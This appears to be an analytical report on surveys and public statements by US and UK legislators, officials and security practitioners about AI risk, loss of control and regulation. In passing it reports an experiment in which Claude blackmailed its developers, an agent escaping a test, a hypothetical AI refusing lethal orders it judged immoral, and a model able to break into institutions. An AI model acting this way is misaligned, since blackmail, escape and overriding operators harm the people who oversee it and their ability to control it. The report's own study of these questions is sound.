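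Several questions asked respondents which of two opposing statements came closer to their view. Asked whether to wait until people know more about AI or regulate it now because waiting is too risky, 65% chose to regulate now. In another pair, 73% agreed that "AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern" rather than that its benefits are tremendous and its risks not too difficult to address. This format probably makes people sound more worried than they are, since a legislator with mild doubts about facial recognition had to call the risks either a major concern or not too difficult to address. The survey's highest figure, 96% support for careful management of AI, is not very informative because almost nobody would oppose it.

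Democrats and Republicans expressed similar levels of general concern, but they disagreed about some uses of AI and about what governments should do.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
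| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: product, news and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Only about 43 Democratic and 84 Republican offices took part, so the smaller gaps between the parties could easily be due to chance. The gaps on police use, autonomous weapons and formal regulation are too large to dismiss as chance. Among Republicans, 53% wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves.

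Jacobson and colleagues also asked offices to rank seven groups by how important it was to hear from them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, a big difference for a question like this. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies such as the United Nations. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. If these preferences still hold, the corporate lobbyists who now work on AI start with an advantage in Republican offices.

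The researchers then looked at how legislators had handled real bills. The sponsor of a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial originally wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Some colleagues denied that racial bias was a problem. Supporters dropped that requirement, kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and won a unanimous vote. In Colorado, race remained central to the debate over a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on party lines.

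Legislators from both parties could agree that AI had social and ethical risks as long as nobody specified which ones. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Their evidence is thin, since they studied only four cases, all bills that became law. But their suspicion is a good reason not to treat the 73% as a majority for any particular measure.

### Correcting for party

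Republicans made up 65% of the survey's respondents but only 54% of all state legislators. Democrats made up 33% instead of 45%. Pollsters often correct this kind of imbalance by reweighting, which means counting each group's answers in proportion to its true size. For the item on social and ethical risks, the calculation is:

0.45 × 76% + 0.54 × 70% = 72.0%

Independents, the remaining 1% of legislators, could add at most one point, so the corrected figure is 72–73%. Reweighting changes the figure little because the two parties gave similar answers. The effect is roughly the change in a party's share multiplied by the gap between the parties' answers, so a 12-point change in share and a six-point gap shift the figure by about 0.7 points.

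The correction matters more where the parties disagree. The party figures imply that 47–49% of the sample wanted formal regulation. Using the true party shares raises this to 51–52%, a bare majority.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares opinion before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers put the same questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later. These officials make policy, but not in a state or national legislature. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

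Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74%. The rise is too large to be sampling error, because the margin of error on the difference is only about six percentage points. A change in party balance cannot explain it either, since the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican and Republicans were less supportive of regulation. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed different people each year, so they could not track whether individuals changed their minds.

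Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so these results do not establish that ChatGPT changed Republicans' views more than Democrats'.

Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% thought AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. But in their main analysis, the researchers found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect specific areas, such as jobs or democracy. Perhaps a year of news coverage changed officials' general mood about AI more than their beliefs about specific harms.

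Most of the harms that officials expected by 2050 were familiar. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. 48% expected job losses in their own communities, while 17% expected gains. The most catastrophic item on the list was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely.

Party affiliation predicted officials' policy preferences better than their fears about AI. Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life, yet they were less supportive of most of the policies they were asked about. Making legislators more worried about AI may therefore not make them favour regulation, since a Republican may agree that AI is dangerous but trust the government even less than the technology.

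Some of the policy questions were also easy to agree with. For example, 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". That phrase combines three aims and leaves out what a company would have to do and who would check. But 58% opposed a universal basic income, a policy with an obvious cost.

If they had to make decisions about AI, 30% of officials said they would feel adequately informed, and just over half said they would not (Hatz and colleagues give both 52% and 54%). Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject.

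### British MPs and the margin of error

UK MPs reported similar gaps in their knowledge at about the same time. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), the polling company YouGov questioned 108 of the 650 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023. Of these, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. At least 21% of the sample were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling they understood those implications.

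According to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, 6% of the MPs surveyed thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to handle AI. The article describes Labour as "even more sceptical" than the Conservatives because the figure was 6% for Labour and 7% for the Conservatives. If the sample matched the make-up of the Commons, it contained about 33 Labour MPs and 59 Conservatives, so the difference is between roughly two Labour MPs and four Conservatives.

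Appraise, an AI policy network, has no obvious reason to make MPs sound afraid of AI. Its co-founder James Boyd-Wallis told UKTN that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" risked distracting people from the benefits and risks of AI today.

How far could the results be from the true figures for all 650 MPs? If YouGov had picked its 108 members at random and all of them had replied, the margin of error would be:

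1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *p* is the share giving a particular answer, *n* is the number of replies, and *N* is the size of the whole group. The factor 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true figure in about 95% of such samples. Pollsters usually set *p* to 0.5, which produces the widest margin. With 108 replies, the first two terms give 9.4 points.

The last term is the finite-population correction, which accounts for the share of the House that YouGov questioned. If it had questioned all 650 MPs, there would be no sampling error. It questioned 108, about a sixth, so the correction is 0.914, which reduces the margin to 8.6 points. On these assumptions, the true share of optimistic MPs was probably between 35% and 53%.

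That range applies to May 2023. The July 2024 general election replaced about half of the House, so the survey is now weak evidence about what current MPs think.

### Why these calculations do not cure non-response

Reweighting survey results by party assumes that the Democrats who replied resemble those who didn't, and likewise for Republicans. Calculating a margin of error assumes that chance alone decided who ended up in the sample, including who replied.

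With a response rate of 2%, a small departure from these assumptions can have a large effect. Even if state legislators in 2021 were evenly split on whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, the survey would have produced a figure of 73% if 2.6% of the concerned offices and 1.0% of the others had replied. The standard margin of error for 129 replies, about 8.6 points, would not reflect this 23-point error. Reweighting by party wouldn't correct it either if concerned offices in both parties were more likely to reply.

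The true figure could also be higher than 73%. An email about AI policy probably appeals to offices already interested in AI, but they may be interested because they are enthusiastic about it. Jacobson and colleagues found that their sample closely matched all state legislators on sex, chamber and years in office, but nobody has data on every legislator's interest in AI for the same comparison. Appraise describes its MPs as representative of the make-up of the Commons, but this doesn't show that their interest in AI is typical either.

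Researchers could keep contacting a small random sample of the offices that ignored the first invitation and see whether their answers differ from those of the offices that responded. Even 50 replies from this group might be more informative than several hundred more from volunteers.

### Ohio legislators and congressional staffers in 2026

Much more recent figures come from Ohio, where the Gongwer-Werth poll regularly surveys state legislators anonymously. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes a survey of 2 March 2026 with six questions on AI. Of the 132 members, 40 replied, and most of the 40 said they used AI in their work.

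Democrats and Republicans disagreed about who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 73% chose the federal government and 7% the states, with 20% undecided. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government and 40% the states, while 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation at all. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% would represent 11 people. Even with the finite-population correction, the margin of error is about 13 points for all 40 respondents and much wider for each party.

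Republicans controlled both the Ohio legislature and Congress in March 2026, so the party difference was not simply a matter of Democrats choosing the level of government that their own party ran. Many in the AI industry want a single national law in place of state laws, but only about seven of the 25 Republicans preferred federal regulation. The sample is too small to establish that Republican state legislators would resist such a law, but it suggests that some would.

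Only 10% of the Ohio respondents said they saw AI primarily in terms of job losses, and one person (3%) said people should avoid it. Axios concludes that state legislators see AI as a positive development. But a question about someone's primary view can miss their other concerns. A legislator who mostly thinks of AI as a useful way to summarise bills may also think it could be catastrophic.

The news outlet Punchbowl News runs a survey of senior congressional staffers called *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. In April 2026 it asked how likely various measures were to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Only 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans), while 43% expected a law to protect children online and 37% expected one on the structure of cryptocurrency markets. The published results do not include a sample size, so readers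 cannot calculate a margin of error.

The 11% figure was a forecast, so it is weak evidence of what staffers wanted. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, about an earlier Canvass, reported that most respondents thought Congress should take the lead. The two results would be consistent if staffers wanted a law but expected their leaders to disagree about its contents.

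The forecasts are also hard to interpret because "framework" could mean strict safety rules for the most advanced models or a light national standard that overrides stricter state laws. A Democrat who answered "unlikely" may have been predicting the defeat of a bill she opposed. The staffers answered before the Hugging Face attack in July and the elections in November, either of which could have changed their forecasts.

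The headline about the earlier survey attributes the staffers' answers to "lawmakers". Senior staffers often know the views of the member they work for well, and they may be better than most members at predicting whether a bill will reach a vote. But their own opinions can differ from the member's, and a legislator who reads that headline would get a false impression of what colleagues had said.

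### National security practitioners on AGI and loss of control

One recent survey of policymakers asks directly about AGI and loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Some 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. Congress was one of many places they had worked, along with the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. More than 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were probably better informed about AI than most of their colleagues and may also have been more worried.

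The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The partnership could have influenced which questions the researchers asked and who agreed to take part, but it doesn't discredit the answers.

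On timing, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. They expected systems resembling superintelligence to follow about five years later.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

These people were much less worried about catastrophe. Only a quarter put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, even though that question covered a considerably longer period. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% of them put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more but the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Many of them must have been thinking of events that people could survive and perhaps reverse, such as an agent escaping from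 a test. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 33% as the chance of the permanent loss of power that Russell described to the Senate.

Among respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they personally considered acceptable, 61% gave an estimate "at or above" that level. This includes people whose two numbers were equal, such as someone who estimated a 1% risk and would accept 1%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but without knowing how many gave equal numbers, a reader can't tell whether a majority found the risk unacceptable.

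The practitioners also ranked misuse above loss of control. When choosing the top three threats from advanced AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. They agreed far more about particular prohibitions than about how likely the dangers were. For example, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67% supported a ban on autonomous cyber operations.

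In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias, so sample size cannot ensure this.

The survey closed on 15 July, a few days before OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and two weeks before Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Although the report discusses these events at length, respondents' high estimates for loss of control were not a reaction to the disclosures, and estimates might well be higher today.

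### What researchers have not asked legislators

Researchers have rarely asked legislators about loss of control or extinction. The questionnaires from Jacobson and colleagues and from Hatz and colleagues contain nothing about either subject, and the reported results from the British MPs, the Ohio legislators and the congressional staffers don't mention them.

| Respondents | Date | Replies | Closest reported item to loss of control or extinction |
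|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislative offices | 2021–22 | 129 | Risks and benefits of autonomous weapons |
| Local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | 1,028 | Great-power war; AI's overall effect to 2100 |
| British MPs | May 2023 | 108 | Concern about the speed of AI development |
| Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 40 | Whether people should avoid AI |
| Senior congressional staffers | April 2026 | not published | Whether a federal AI framework would pass |
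| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | 111 | Probability that AI operates outside human control |

The early researchers had understandable reasons for leaving these subjects out. Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from an existing study of public and expert opinion so that they could compare the results, and they sent out the questionnaire when few legislators had heard anyone predict human extinction from AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions according to their own priorities. They knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers' opinions on AI, in which 690 local officials answered questions about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

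The omission matters because the existing answers are compatible with almost any level of concern about extinction. A legislator who thinks AI might kill everyone and one who worries about biased hiring software would both agree that its "social and ethical risks are a major concern". An official who expects AI's effect by 2100 to be "very negative" might be thinking of human extinction, mass unemployment or the end of privacy. Blumenthal and Altman misunderstood each other in the same way in 2023.

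A better survey would ask separately about loss of control and extinction, specify a time frame for each, and ask which laws the respondent would support. It would also include a "don't know" option, because a legislator who has no opinion needs different information from one who has considered the argument and rejected it. Hatz and colleagues note that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, and about a quarter of the local officials said they did not know how AI would affect the chance of a great-power war. Many legislators might say the same about extinction.

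## What members of Congress say in public about advanced AI

No published survey has asked members of Congress about extinction, but some have raised the subject themselves. Their remarks are scattered across hearing transcripts, speeches, podcasts and press releases. In January 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, used language models to read them. The resulting post, *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026), found about 20 members who seemed to take AGI seriously. Some feared losing control of AI, while others feared losing an AI race with China.

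### How statements became scores

zroe1 first used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with web search, to look up every current member of Congress and save quotations and notes on that person's position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then used this material to give each member three scores. One was for how "AGI-pilled" the member was, which is slang for being convinced that AGI is a real and important prospect. The others were for concern about existential risk and for focus on competition between the United States and China. Finally, zroe1 plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

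The instructions defined the highest score for existential risk as thinking AI is a risk to humanity, "not just the US". Without that wording, GPT-4o might have counted fear of Chinese AI as fear of extinction.

A language model can give the same text a score of 90 on one attempt and 30 on the next. In the comments under *What Washington Says About AGI*, zroe1 explains that the final score is an average of the possible answers, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. If GPT-4o had a 60% chance of answering 90 and a 40% chance of answering 30, the score would be:

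0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66

Averaging makes the scores more stable, but it can't correct a model's consistent errors in scoring politicians. It can also hide uncertainty. A reader would probably take 66 to mean "fairly convinced", when the model's output was split between "very convinced" and "not very".

The China scale also runs from 0 to 100, with three defined points.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
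| 0 | The member doesn't mention China when discussing AI, or doesn't think it relevant |
| 50 | China is one reason for the member's position, but not the only one |
| 100 | China is the only reason, and the member treats an AI race as a serious concern |

This scale partly measures how much a member has said. A member whose only statement on AI is a press release about beating China could score 100, while a member who has given ten speeches about China and one about deepfakes should score closer to 50. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it covers both members who never mentioned China and members who think China is irrelevant.

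*What Washington Says About AGI* reports that most members who talk about AI have China in mind, and that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China.

### Twenty-one members out of 535

The post names 21 of the 535 members of Congress (3.9%) who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. zroe1 found no obvious link between ideology and taking AGI seriously, and the even party split fits that. But the parties differ in what worries them. The post gives each member a short label, and these labels fall into three groups.

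| Label in the post | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Somewhat or possibly concerned about safety | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mainly or only concerned about the race with China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The first group has 11 members, about 2% of Congress. One of them, Jill Tokuda, is included based on what the post calls "very limited public statements".

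The post found that, among all the members it scored, most of those with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats, although the chart otherwise looked mostly like noise. It also tentatively suggested that politicians at both extremes worry more than moderates. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, which zroe1 accepted as reasonable. Congress has few moderates, so a chart would show few worried moderates even if moderates were just as likely to worry as everyone else.

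### Losing control or losing a race

Sanders has said the fear of AI running the world is "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and physicist, compares the development of AI to evolution, which has produced many living things that survive by deception. Brad Sherman, another Democrat, points out that things went badly for the Neanderthals the last time a more intelligent species appeared. Don Beyer argues that Congress shouldn't ignore even a one in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity, because "one in a 1000 happens".

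Rick Crawford, a Republican representative from Arkansas, also thinks AI is moving faster than many people realise, but he draws a different conclusion, that the stakes for national security "couldn't be higher" in the race against China. Nancy Mace says that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

Several members seem to have both of these fears. Bruce Westerman, a Republican whom the post puts in the race group, has said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and it is now a race. Nathaniel Moran, whom the post counts as concerned about safety, wants to invest in ways to understand and control AI systems but is also very focused on China. Tokuda has asked whether any state, including the United States, could lose control of its AI and create an independent actor that every country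 would have to face.

The groups may therefore disagree more about whether anyone can slow AI down than about how dangerous it is. Westerman's remark is about as gloomy as Sanders's. But Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while a legislator who believes the race is unavoidable has reason to oppose any rule that might slow American companies. Someone with Moran's combination of views could support more safety research and still vote against a pause.

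zroe1 gives one section the heading "Those who know the technology fear it", because three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. This is weak evidence, since it starts with worried members and then looks at their education. There is also a counterexample on the same list. Eric Burlison, a Republican whom the post describes as concerned only about losing to China, worked for years as a software engineer, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

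### Errors in the list

People have checked the quotations more carefully than the scores. zroe1 verified every quotation in the post and many others in the data, and found at least one minor mistake. For the scores, the post says only that some spot-checks looked reasonable. It doesn't give the number checked, how often a human reader agreed with GPT-4o, or the score a member needed to get onto the list. The data and code are public, so two people could score a random sample of members without seeing the model's numbers and then compare the results.

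Some of the quotations are poor evidence for the labels beside them. Burlison says that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never thought about AGI would accept. To show that Josh Hawley is concerned about safety, the post quotes him as saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". For Dan Crenshaw, the post has no quotation, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone.

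The list also omits people who arguably belong on it. Checking the quotations already found would not reveal these omissions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes in detail a June 2025 hearing of a House committee on competition with China. Of the members on the list, Tokuda, Moran and Raja Krishnamoorthi spoke there. Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a rogue AI army, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them, and that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. Neal Dunn raised an experiment in which Claude had blackmailed its developers. Seth Moulton proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI. Johnson, Dunn and Moulton are not on the list.

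Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress, and the post leaves them out of its charts. Some of them may have made statements that the search missed. The share of all members who take AGI seriously is 3.9% if none of these 151 do and 32% if all of them do. The true figure is surely much nearer the bottom of that range, but the post's data don't show how near. The post counts members whose comments about AGI can be found by a web search, and they are probably fewer than those who have thought about it.

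Members who do speak may not act on what they say. A commenter who works in policy warned readers of *What Washington Says About AGI* that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to object to. Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told Roll Call in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that existential risk still concerned him. But *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico report from his time as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, described him as unconvinced that Congress must crack down on advanced AI. He said that being scared of the most capable models was not enough and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Both positions appear sincere, but a score for concern measures only the first.

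### Staff, press offices and parties

Staffers write much of what members of Congress publish, and some staffers now use chatbots. When a language model is used to score a politician's statements, another model may have written them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record as the summary of an amendment, including the words "Claude responded:".

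In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that newer members use AI more in their speeches. AI-assisted speeches are wordier and mention fewer specific bills, but he found no sign that AI had changed members' policy positions. That is reassuring, although he relied on Claude to score the texts. Vaguer speeches could still make it harder to tell what a member believes.

Party messaging affects how members present their concerns. Moran justified research on controlling AI by citing President Trump's AI action plan, which probably made the idea easier for fellow Republicans to accept. Republicans who privately fear loss of control may find it safer to talk about China, and Democrats with the same fear may find it easier to talk about the power of large companies. The partisan difference in the table may therefore be larger than the actual difference in belief.

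Press offices then choose which words to promote. The post quotes Blumenthal as saying, "The urgency here demands action. The future is not science fiction or fantasy." These lines, which mention neither AGI nor extinction, come from a hearing on 25 July 2023, two and a half years before the post appeared. They appear at the top of his office's press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The office's summary of his speech mentions biological threats, nuclear weapons and lost jobs, but extinction appears only in the transcript below it.

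### The Senate hearing of July 2023

In the speech, Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept calling AI "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine held their attention. He told the three witnesses, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, that their written testimony reinforced these fears. He called their account objective and fact-based, and said the dangers included "potentially even human extinction". Ten weeks earlier, he had taken Altman's sentence about extinction to be about jobs.

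He still worried about unemployment, which he again called potentially one of the worst nightmares. "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs", he said. He proposed independent testing, licences for high-risk AI development, and an agency whose work would include researching countermeasures against systems that resist being turned off. But his first questions to the witnesses were about threats to the 2024 election.

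The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present. The others who spoke early had quite different concerns. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians. They asked these questions after Amodei had warned of large-scale biological attacks within two to three years and Russell had testified about loss of control.

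*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a release from Hawley's office, highlighted his questions about Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Neither the opening of that release nor the summary in Blumenthal's mentions that extinction came up at the hearing.

### The House roundtable of April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and the post appeared on 16 January 2026, so zroe1's searches took place between those dates. The list therefore excludes anything members said later, such as Representative Greg Casar's support for the superintelligence ban that he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September, according to Sanders's office.

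A roundtable on AI and American power, held by two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee on 16 April 2026, was an early sign of how quickly the list was becoming outdated. Burlison, one of the two chairs, said in his prepared remarks that America "can and must win" the competition over AI. He argued that red tape slows American companies without making AI safer. The guests included executives from the tractor maker John Deere and a manufacturing start-up, but nobody from a leading AI developer.

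AP reported that the members quickly moved beyond that agenda. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, the other Republican chair, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images using someone's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran and to AI's energy demand. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral, which would be a kind of loss of control.

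Other members raised longer-term risks. Dave Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible rules in place and imagined the house "on fire" ten years later. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

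Of the eight members whose remarks AP reported, only Burlison was on the January list. The other seven had not necessarily come to believe in AGI, since most of them raised dangers that don't depend on it, and Crane asked a question without saying what he thought the answer was. Still, Crane, a Republican, was asking about human destruction at an event called to discuss how America could win. Many members were also uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break into major institutions. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told the members he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but he still urged the government to fund safety research seriously.

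## Where legislators and insiders agree and differ, and why

Hardly anyone has asked legislators and insiders the same questions about AI. The closest match comes from two surveys done before ChatGPT's release. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed the US public and a group they called experts. Jacobson and colleagues reused many of those questions in their survey of state legislative offices.

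### The shared questions

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students in April and May 2021. The students had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech and received course credit for taking part. About 94% had technical degrees and most worked in computing while they studied, but few were insiders, since only 12% worked directly in AI.

Both teams gave respondents a similar definition of AI and asked how far they agreed that it should be "carefully managed". Among the state offices, 96% agreed. The public and the students also agreed strongly, with the students 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale. The surveys were less than a year apart, so the difference in samples matters more than the difference in dates. Because almost everyone agreed, the answers show little more than that, before ChatGPT, neither legislators' offices nor people training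 in technology wanted to leave AI entirely unmanaged.

The two surveys asked about government regulation in different formats, so their results can't be compared directly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked whether the government should regulate AI, and the students and the public gave almost identical answers, even though the students were much keener on using it (by 1.17 points). The students' answers show that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to regulate it. Jacobson and colleagues offered three options, and about half of the offices chose formal regulation.

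The surveys also included the same short descriptions of five uses of AI, each with a benefit and a danger. The students said whether they supported each use, and the offices said whether its risks outweighed its benefits, so only each group's ranking of the uses can be compared. The students were wary of autonomous weapons, recommendation systems and predictive policing, but overwhelmingly supported self-driving cars and the automation of labour. Democratic offices divided the five uses the same way. Republican offices worried most about recommendation systems and least about predictive policing and the automation of labour.

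On these uses of AI, Democratic offices seem to have agreed more with computing students than with Republican offices. That may reflect politics more than expertise, since the students were more liberal than the public. The comparison also relies on only about 43 Democratic offices.

### How specialists differ from voters

Several researchers have compared the views of AI specialists with those of ordinary voters. These comparisons are only a rough guide to which way technical knowledge shifts people's views, because legislators aren't ordinary voters and most specialists aren't insiders.

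*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered US voters on 18 risks, ranging from discrimination to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more damaging than the researchers did, and also more likely, including the existential ones. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much worse if they happened.

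Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the researchers are complacent or the voters alarmist. Their sample of researchers is also small and self-selected. They emailed 8,000 people, offering $50 for ten minutes' work, and 1.5% agreed to take part.

Still, these results cast doubt on the assumption that legislators would be more afraid if they knew more about AI. If legislators thought like ordinary voters, they would already be more worried than the typical specialist.

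Pew Research Center (2025) also found experts far more positive about AI than the public. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of experts and 23% of US adults expected AI to be beneficial for jobs. Yet 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew found that both groups worried more about regulation being too lax than about it being excessive.

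On jobs, state legislators' views looked closer to those of Pew's experts than to those of the public. Only about a fifth of the offices that answered Jacobson and colleagues thought the risks of automating labour outweighed the benefits. But the offices answered before ChatGPT's release and Pew's respondents answered in 2024, so legislators may since have moved closer to their voters.

### Seven questions side by side

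The table below gives the best available finding for each group. "Matched" means both groups answered the same question. "Loosely comparable" means the finding is relevant but the wording, date or type of respondent differs. "Missing" means no published survey or count covers the question. Only two of the 14 findings are matched.

| Question | Legislators and their offices | Insiders and AI specialists |
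|---|---|---|
| Does AI need careful management? | Matched: 96% of state offices agreed (2021–22) | Matched: technical students agreed more strongly than the public (2021) |
| How soon may AGI come? | Missing | Loosely comparable: published researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could outdo workers at every task (2024) |
| Is loss of control a serious possibility? | Loosely comparable: 11 of 535 members of Congress had voiced concern about the safety of AGI (by January 2026) | Loosely comparable: 46% of published researchers had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals (2024) |
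| Which harms come first? | Loosely comparable: data privacy was the most popular subject for a law, with support from 64% of state offices (2021–22) | Loosely comparable: 83% of published researchers had substantial or extreme concern about false information (2024) |
| Can companies police themselves? | Loosely comparable: 8% of Republican state offices chose self-regulation (2021–22) | Loosely comparable: about 15% of machine-learning researchers would have companies manage the risks (published 2024) |
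| What would regulation cost? | Loosely comparable: Republican state offices were somewhat likelier than Democratic ones to say it would stifle innovation (2021–22) | Missing |
| How much does China matter? | Loosely comparable: 7 of the 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously were mainly or only worried about the race (by January 2026) | Missing |

The best substitute for legislators' views on AGI timing is IST's 2026 survey of national security practitioners, most of whom expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032. That is ten years before the researchers' date, but the researchers' standard, beating every worker at every task, is higher than "AGI-like", and they answered about a year and a half earlier. So there is little reason to think that officials who work on AI expect AGI later than researchers do. Legislators who don't work on AI may have no date in mind.

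Insiders disagree so much about loss of control that a sceptical legislator can find eminent insiders who agree with them. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) found that computer science professors at leading US universities were also split over when, or whether, AI would escape human control. Congress and the laboratory employees who signed the July letter probably do hold different views. But those employees chose to sign, and worried legislators may stay silent, so nobody can say how wide the gap is.

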